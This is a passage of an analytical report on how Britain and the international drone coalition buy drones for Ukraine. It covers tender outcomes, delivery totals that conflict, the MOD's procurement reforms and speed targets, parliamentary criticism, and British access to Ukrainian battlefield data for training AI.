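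This was also the first round open to Ukrainian manufacturers. They submitted 26% of the bids for the improved FPV drones and 32% of those for interceptors, the largest share of any country, according to sUAS News' *Ukrainian UAV Manufacturers Ace International Drone Coalition Tenders* (2024).

### One winner out of 163

In July 2025 the coalition announced the result of a competition for drones that can guide themselves, which had drawn 163 bids. Experts evaluated 31 companies in person and gave 14 of them test orders. Six passed the trials in Latvia and went on to trials in Ukraine, where one succeeded. The winner, a Latvian company that the coalition did not name, gained the right to a contract worth about €24 million, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvian company wins 24 million euro international Drone Coalition procurement* (2025).

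This was almost certainly the tender for large FPV drones, although the ministry did not specify which one it was. Chernohorenko described those drones as having autonomous functions, and the 14 test orders fit within that tender's limit of 15 but exceed the reconnaissance tender's limit of about ten. If so, the competition took 314 days from launch to result, three months longer than the first.

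The trials in Ukraine are the most informative part. An FPV pilot controls the drone over one radio link and receives its video over another, and a jammer can drown out either. A company can list its radio frequencies in a bid, but it can't prove there that the links will hold near a Russian jammer, or that the drone will still find its target if they fail. A test range can reproduce some of these conditions, but five of the six designs that passed in Latvia failed in Ukraine, so either the conditions there were harder or the Ukrainian testers applied a stricter standard.

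Resilience Media's *Western-built Drones Can't Deal With Electronic Warfare. One Latvian Drone Manufacturer Could* (2025) attributes the result to jamming. That is plausible, but the Latvian announcement gives no reasons for the failures, and a drone can also fail because of its range, reliability or controls. The headline is also too broad, since Ukrainian firms had probably entered the same competition and none won either. They may have been eliminated at an earlier stage, for instance because they could not show that they would deliver enough drones on time.

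The result also casts some doubt on the first order. The Latvian ministry's account of that competition mentions only tests in Latvia, which five of the 15 designs passed. If the coalition had required a second round in Ukraine, it might have bought fewer than 30,000 drones, or bought them from fewer companies.

Two of the five winners in the first competition were Latvian, as was the only winner in this one. Latvian firms can practise at the range where the coalition holds its tests. The ministry says that all companies in the procurement programme may use it, but a local firm can do so more easily. The Ukrainian trials are valuable partly because Latvian companies have no home advantage there.

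### Interceptors and reconnaissance drones

The interceptor programme grew beyond its tender. In October 2025 the UK government said that interceptors were being tested on the battlefield and that the coalition would soon award contracts for around 35,000 "interceptor systems". The UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit* reports that Al Carns, then Armed Forces Minister, told the summit in May 2026 that the coalition had delivered 150,000 interceptors through a programme called Project Archangel.

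The two numbers may describe roughly the same order. The 2024 tender required one system to destroy five drones. If each system still contained about five interceptors, 35,000 systems would contain 175,000. This is only a guess. Neither statement identifies the manufacturers or the price.

Less is known about the reconnaissance tender. Companies had six weeks from contract to deliver their test systems. The UK Ministry of Defence (2025) valued the test orders at £2.25 million, or more than £110,000 for each of the 20 systems. The coalition has announced no winner that can be tied to this tender.

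### Joint tenders or Ukrainian factories?

When the first competition opened, the British government said it wanted Western industry to make drones at scale and at an affordable price. Latvia also wants a secure supply of drone parts in the West and stronger allied forces, and Sprūds has said that the spending should benefit the Latvian economy. Joint tenders also give small donors access to testing and contract staff that they would struggle to provide alone.

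The argument about scale is weak for ordinary FPV drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says* reported that figure in June 2025, citing Rustem Umerov, then Ukraine's defence minister. At that rate, Ukrainian companies would need less than three days to make 30,000 drones. By November, KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) put capacity at ten million a year and attributed the growth to rapid innovation and low-cost adaptation. Companies can only produce at capacity if somebody pays for the drones, which a donor can do.

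The joint tender did not get a better price either. Germany paid about €90 million for 50,000 Ukrainian-made Shrike FPV drones, according to Defence24's *Germany funds 50,000 strike drones for Ukraine*. That is about €1,800 each, the same as the coalition's average, but the Shrikes come with American software that guides them in the last part of the flight. The comparison is rough because the German order is later and such software has probably become cheaper. Buying in Ukraine can also save time, which is why, according to a British defence source, Ukraine itself would spend much of the package announced in April 2025.

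Chernohorenko, however, wanted drone production to grow in both Ukraine and the West. Valerii Churkin, another deputy defence minister, told the 2025 Riga summit that Ukraine lagged behind Russia in drone technology and production and was "only partially" winning the drone war. Ukraine also depends on imported components, a problem that more orders for Ukrainian factories would not solve but a Western parts industry might.

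On this evidence, a donor that wants large numbers of ordinary FPV drones quickly should buy them in Ukraine. Joint competitions are easier to justify for newer machines, such as interceptors and self-guiding drones, because nobody yet knows which design works and a small test order can prevent a large mistake. Ukrainian firms have been able to enter these competitions since late 2024, so a donor can test designs and still use Ukrainian suppliers. Britain now uses both methods, and all 150,000 drones it promised in June 2026 are to come from Ukrainian manufacturers.

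### Why the totals do not add up

Coalition members have no specific duty to report what they deliver, and Sprūds has said they are reluctant to share numbers. The published totals therefore come from ministers and agencies that count different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 | Sprūds, May 2025 | Drones supplied to Ukraine through the coalition |
| Over 215,000 | Carns, as reported by Militarnyi, by June 2026 | Drones delivered by the coalition |
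| Over 55,000 | DE&S | Uncrewed land, sea and air vehicles it delivered from 2022 to March 2026 |
| 10,000, then 100,000 | Carns, May 2026 | British deliveries in 2024, then in 2025 |

The 215,000 drones consist of 45,000 FPV drones, over 150,000 interceptors and 20,000 reconnaissance drones, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Coalition Delivered Over 200,000 UAVs of Various Types to Ukraine*. The outlet attributes the total to Carns but does not link to a speech or document. The UK Defence Journal's account of his Riga speech confirms the interceptor figure, which is 70% of the total, but does not give the total or the other two figures.

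Some of these figures are consistent with each other. The 45,000 FPV drones could include the 30,000 from the first competition, and so could DE&S's 55,000. Carns's figure of 100,000 for 2025 also suggests that Britain met its target, although the target was for the financial year ending in March 2026.

The interceptors outnumber all the uncrewed vehicles that DE&S had delivered by March 2026 by almost three to one. Unless about 95,000 of them arrived in the following two months, most must have reached Ukraine without appearing in DE&S's count. The Common Fund probably did not pay for all of them either, because the €180 million it had received by May 2025 would have left only about €680 for each interceptor after the two FPV orders. Later contributions may have covered the rest, or individual members may have paid directly.

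The two coalition totals also disagree. Without the interceptors, Carns's figure falls to 65,000. Sprūds had already claimed at least 100,000 in May 2025, five months before the British government said the large interceptor contracts were still to come. Sprūds was probably including drones that members had sent on their own, and Carns may have left out many of those.

Nobody has said how many of the 215,000 drones came from Britain. Adding the British packages to that total could therefore count the same drones twice, and subtracting them would not show how many the other members sent.

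## What officials learned for Britain's own forces

DE&S began applying its experience from Ukraine to routine purchases for Britain's own forces in March 2024, when it set up a second "gateway", or single entry point for requests, modelled on the one it used for Ukraine. According to the National Audit Office, the new gateway handles requests from the Royal Navy, the Army, the Royal Air Force and Strategic Command. DE&S expected to deliver faster because military staff and procurement specialists would start talking earlier.

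The gateway was easy to copy because it needs no new law and puts nobody in danger, but it probably helps British forces less than it helped Ukraine. Kindred's requests to DE&S already had ministers' approval and money from the Treasury's Reserve. The four British commands have their own priorities, and their requests must compete for the MOD's ordinary budget. A single entry point does not decide which ones get funded. The auditors recorded that DE&S expected the gateway to save time, but they gave no figure for the saving.

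James Cartlidge, the procurement minister when DE&S made the change, later told the Commons that buying for Ukraine had been "like a parallel universe", according to Parallel Parliament's *Use of Drones in Defence Debate* (2025). He said the contrast with buying for Britain's own forces was most striking for drones.

Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly of DE&S told the Lords that speed depends on how much procurement, financial and commercial risk officials will accept, according to the International Relations and Defence Committee's *SDR implementation* (2026). She deliberately left safety off that list. The MOD can take these risks for its own forces too, and sometimes has. After Britain gave Ukraine NLAW anti-tank missiles from its stores, DE&S used the same freedoms to buy replacements. In the Defence Committee's *Introductory session with the National Armaments Director* (2025), Reilly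 said it moved "just as quickly". But the NLAW was already in British service, so DE&S did not have to develop or approve a new weapon.

Buying for Ukraine can also create suppliers for Britain. Sheffield Forgemasters started making gun barrels for Ukraine and got a British contract soon afterwards.

### Why British forces cannot skip the tests

DE&S told the auditors in 2024 that it could not use some of its Ukraine procurement methods for British forces. The main one was reduced testing, which Ukraine accepted to get weapons sooner. On delivery, Ukraine also takes on liability for malfunctions, which would otherwise rest with the manufacturer or the British government.

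Britain cannot transfer liability in this way when it buys for itself. The MOD is the buyer, the owner and the employer of the people who use the weapon. If a drone explodes on its launcher, the ministry must deal with any injuries to soldiers and may have to pay compensation. It already faces many personal injury claims. Jeremy Pocklington, its most senior civil servant, told MPs in March 2026 that these had increased, particularly for hearing loss, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Ministry of Defence Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2026).

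The balance of risks is also different for British forces. A Ukrainian unit that waits a year for a fully tested drone may lose people in the meantime, whereas a British unit in training usually gains little from getting the drone early, and an accident would be hard to justify. The MOD also has to fly its drones in peacetime airspace. Calvin Bailey, a Labour MP, told Pearce that Britain could clear drones for Ukraine "almost instantly", while its own rules kept manufacturers from flying in British airspace. By 2024, aviation restrictions had already limited the drone training Britain could give Ukrainian recruits.

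More testing does not guarantee safety, however. The Army's Ajax armoured vehicle had covered 42,000km in trials before an incident involving 30 soldiers in November 2025. The MOD then stopped using it while investigators looked for the cause.

Cheap drones that fly once probably need different tests from longer-lived aircraft. A drone that lasts 20 minutes does not need an airframe proven to survive 20 years, and if one in ten misses its target, the user can launch another. But the warhead, fuse and battery spend months in storage and transport beside British soldiers, and a fault in them is as dangerous in a £1,500 drone as in an expensive missile. The MOD could test those parts thoroughly and approve them for use in many designs. Manufacturers could then change the camera, radio or software without repeating all the tests, which may otherwise take so long that the design is out of date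 before they end.

The MOD has taken a step in this direction. Reilly told MPs that it has a weapons improvement programme, which looks at accepting other forces' test data. She did not say whether that would include Ukrainian combat experience, which would be the most useful data for small drones.

### From lessons to targets

The Conservative government published a drone strategy and a new procurement model in February 2024. The model made "spiral development" the normal approach, in which the MOD buys a working version, gives it to the forces and improves it in stages. This suits drones well, but the government lost office that July, before the model had much time to change anything.

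Labour went further in its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 and the Defence Industrial Strategy that followed in September. The MOD now sorts purchases into three groups, each with its own target. Jim Carter, who runs the commercial side of the NAD Group, gave MPs the targets in December 2025.

| Purchase | Earlier average time to contract | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Major equipment, such as ships and aircraft | Six years | Two years |
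| Upgrades, such as new sensors or weapons | Three years | One year |
| Rapid purchases of commercial technology | Not given | Three months |

Officials have also changed who designs solutions to military problems. The commands used to give DE&S detailed requirements. Now the military describes a problem, and a design team in the NAD Group works with industry to solve it. The drone coalition made much the same change in its tenders in 2024.

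Alongside the review, the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament. The review called for a tenth of the equipment budget to be spent on novel technology. In the Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), Keith Dear, who runs the AI company Cassi, told MPs that officials had resisted defining "novel", so the MOD could meet the target by relabelling existing projects. Dear's company would benefit from more spending on new technology, but his objection is sound, because nobody can check a spending target without knowing what counts towards it.

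A separate body, UK Defence Innovation, has £400 million a year to find new technology and develop it until the forces can buy it. The MOD had originally promised the Defence Investment Plan, its ten-year spending plan, for autumn 2025, but still had not published it in mid-June 2026. Pearce told the Lords that the delay was holding back companies, which wanted to know what the MOD would buy before they invested. By July ministers were citing the published plan, which included £790 million for integrated air and missile defence, according to Westminster Brief's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*.

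The drone coalition has a direct link to British forces through its leader, Brigadier Stu Nasse, who is also deputy head of the Uncrewed Systems Centre. In October 2026 he said that government, industry and the military must work together "earlier and more closely", according to the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). Reilly described the centre as Europe's largest facility for flying such drones. She separately listed a drone centre of excellence in Swindon, which the MOD had opened that June. Pearce wants to use the Swindon centre to connect drones, sensors and weapons from different makers.

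Under an agreement called Project Lyra, companies can also send Ukrainian technology to Britain for engineers to work on and return, although Ukrainian law restricts these exports in wartime. Reilly said no other country had such an agreement.

### Are the targets being met?

The best evidence covers small, simple purchases. In June 2026 Carter told the Lords that contracts on the MOD's "low-complexity" route were taking about 60 days on average. Commercial X, a small team that Pearce said had been told "Rules don't apply", had placed about 940 contracts, each taking 54 days on average, or 44 days in the current year. Two-thirds of them went to small and medium-sized companies.

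Both averages are well under three months. They do not quite prove that the MOD is meeting its target, because neither group exactly matches the category of rapid commercial purchases. Carter also gave no earlier average for similar contracts, so readers cannot tell how much faster they have become. Commercial X can only sign contracts worth up to £50 million, which excludes most of the purchases that used to take years.

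For major equipment and upgrades, Carter gave examples instead of averages. The MOD signed the contract for DragonFire, a laser weapon, in five months, and expects to put it on a destroyer in 2027, five years earlier than planned. Officials naturally choose their best cases, so this impressive result may not be typical. It is also too early to judge fully whether major programmes reach a contract within two years, because one that began when the review came out has until mid-2027 to do so.

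The Lords asked Pearce what measures would show progress. He said he did not think anyone could manage what they could not measure. When asked whether the measures were in place to his satisfaction, he answered, "Not yet, but we are working on it." He planned to judge the group by what it delivered and promised to share the figures with the committee. He warned, however, that such a system usually takes a year or more to settle in.

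The answer is frank, but it reveals a serious gap. The MOD had been buying for Ukraine for more than four years by then. Carter reported that over 70% of procurements in May 2026 used one of the new faster routes, but that figure shows how widely teams have adopted the routes, not whether soldiers get equipment sooner. The targets have the same weakness because they cover only the period up to the contract. A team could meet its target by signing early and leaving the difficult work until afterwards.

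Individual accountability is also weak. The industrial strategy assigns each promise to a job title. Dear pointed out that perhaps half of senior civil servants change jobs within two years, so the person who made a promise will often have left before anyone can judge the result.

### StormShroud and the low-cost interceptors

StormShroud is the best example of a fast drone purchase for British forces. DE&S delivered it to the Royal Air Force in under six months. It flies ahead of crewed fighters and jams enemy radar, so that air defence crews struggle to find the fighters.

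The MOD achieved this speed with StormShroud largely by combining two existing products, Tekever's AR3 surveillance drone and a jammer made by Leonardo. Tekever had already supplied the AR3 to Ukraine. DE&S had used a similar method in 2022, when it fitted sights to surplus guns for Ukraine. StormShroud shows that the approach can work for Britain too, at least where suitable parts exist.

The StormShroud purchase does not show that British purchasing has become faster in general. The six months may exclude any earlier work on the jammer or the requirement. StormShroud is also a specialised aircraft bought in small numbers. An army that wants tens of thousands of attack drones has to solve other problems, such as production capacity, explosive safety, storage and training.

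In July 2026 the MOD awarded three companies £3.16 million, or about £1 million per company, to develop low-cost interceptors, which destroy drones and other airborne threats. Frankenberg Technologies, Greenjets and Cambridge Aerospace will develop their designs and test them in trials later in the year, according to the MOD's *UK leads Europe with contracts for low-cost air defence systems*. The money does not buy a stock of weapons.

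Britain was the first of five countries to award contracts under the programme, which also includes France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Each country runs its own competition before all five look together for designs they can produce in large numbers. Commercial X placed the British contracts. The MOD has copied one of the better practices of Project Brakestop and the drone coalition, which is to pay several companies for small trials before choosing a winner. These contracts don't show whether the MOD can then buy in bulk, which is the harder question.

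Another purchase from Cambridge Aerospace is stronger evidence of speed. Carter said the MOD had bought the company's Skyhammer anti-drone system and put it into use within four weeks in April 2026. He did not say how many systems it bought.

### How many drones has Britain bought for itself?

There is no reliable public total for the drones Britain has bought. In June 2026 Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie told the officials before the Lords committee that she understood Britain had procured 3,000 drones since 2024, while Ukraine was using 200,000 a month. She added that she could be wrong. At the rate she gave, Ukraine would use 3,000 drones in about 11 hours.

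The officials neither confirmed nor corrected her figure. Reilly replied that Britain does "not need a standing army of drones" but does need the ability to innovate quickly and the training systems to support it. This is reasonable because drones become outdated so fast that a large stockpile could lose much of its value before a war. But a country that keeps few drones needs factories that can produce them almost immediately, with components already secured, and enough drones in peacetime to train its soldiers. Reilly's answer is convincing only if Britain has both, and she gave no figures for either.

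According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that "we procured 10,000 drones in 2024" and that the figure had risen to 100,000. These numbers match the totals for Ukraine, so they may not refer to drones bought for Britain's own forces.

Pearce told MPs in December 2025 that the MOD had spent £140 million on drones that year, including £30 million on defences against them. Britain invested £600 million in drones for Ukraine in the same financial year. The comparison is rough, and Pearce did not say how much of the £140 million had bought finished drones.

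### The criticism from Parliament

At the same hearing, two MPs compared Britain unfavourably with Germany. One of them, the Conservative Jesse Norman, asked whether Britain was weakening itself by taking investment in drones less seriously. Pearce replied that Britain was taking drones "very seriously", and mentioned a new Swindon factory owned by the German company Stark. Norman said he had been asking about domestic companies. Pearce answered that a supplier need not be British if it brought jobs, skills and intellectual property to Britain.

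Fred Thomas, a Labour MP, said Germany would send its troops to Lithuania with €350 million worth of one-way attack drones, whereas British troops in Estonia had none. Pearce did not dispute the comparison in his reply, which dealt with how the MOD finds and funds new technology.

Part of Thomas's comparison was out of date within three months. According to Parallel Parliament, Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, said in March 2026 that British forces on Operation Cabrit, the deployment in Estonia, had the Nyan, a one-way attack drone made by the British firm Callen-Lenz. He also said that the Army was reviewing how many such drones to stockpile, with help from DE&S. Thomas had compared a German plan with what British troops already had, which made the gap look wider. But Pollard gave no number or value for the Nyans, so he did not show that Britain was close to Germany in scale.

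In February 2026 Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal now at the think tank Policy Exchange, told the Defence Committee that people in the MOD were "cherry-picking some of the answers" from Ukraine to support "cherished programmes". He wanted an independent commission to judge the lessons. He also called it complacent and "rather arrogant" for officers to say that Britain would not fight as the Ukrainians do.

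Reilly had made a similar point two months earlier, telling MPs that Britain would fight alongside NATO and "in a very different way from the Ukrainians", so it had to be careful to learn the right lessons. The Army now plans for 20% of its equipment to be expensive systems meant to survive, 40% to be cheaper systems it is prepared to lose, and 40% to be consumable. Pearce called this a complete change from five years before. The plan is a fair reply to the charge that the MOD has ignored Ukraine, although Britain does not yet have the force it describes.

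The historian Hew Strachan, who gave evidence beside Stringer, said Britain would certainly try to avoid a long war of attrition but might not be able to. He also warned that a focus on drones could hide other lessons, such as Ukraine's failure to organise conscription properly.

Stringer did not say which programmes officials were protecting, so his charge rests mainly on his experience. An independent review would still be worthwhile, because the ministry has an interest in finding that Ukraine's experience supports what it has already ordered, and it does not yet have good measures that outsiders could use to check.

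### Ukrainian data for British AI

In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training AI on battlefield data. The two governments signed the deal on 24 August, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). In November, 12 UK-based companies won access from among 92 applicants.

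The data comes from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that it includes images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, which developers use to teach software to recognise targets. Ukraine says systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that the platform holds some five million frames, and that the companies must train their models inside Ukraine's protected system because the data cannot leave it.

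This could change how the MOD buys autonomous drones. Buyers could test competing software on the same combat images and reject weak products before paying for flight trials. The MOD may also need to pay to retrain the models regularly, because Russia will change its camouflage and equipment, and a model that works in November may do worse by spring. Spiral development would suit that need better than a contract for a fixed product.

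Good recognition software will not make a drone reliable if it has a poor airframe or a weak radio, though. Five of the six self-guiding designs that the drone coalition sent to Ukraine failed their trials there. The 12 companies may also gain a lasting advantage over the 80 that missed out, so the MOD will need to keep later competitions open to firms that trained their models elsewhere.
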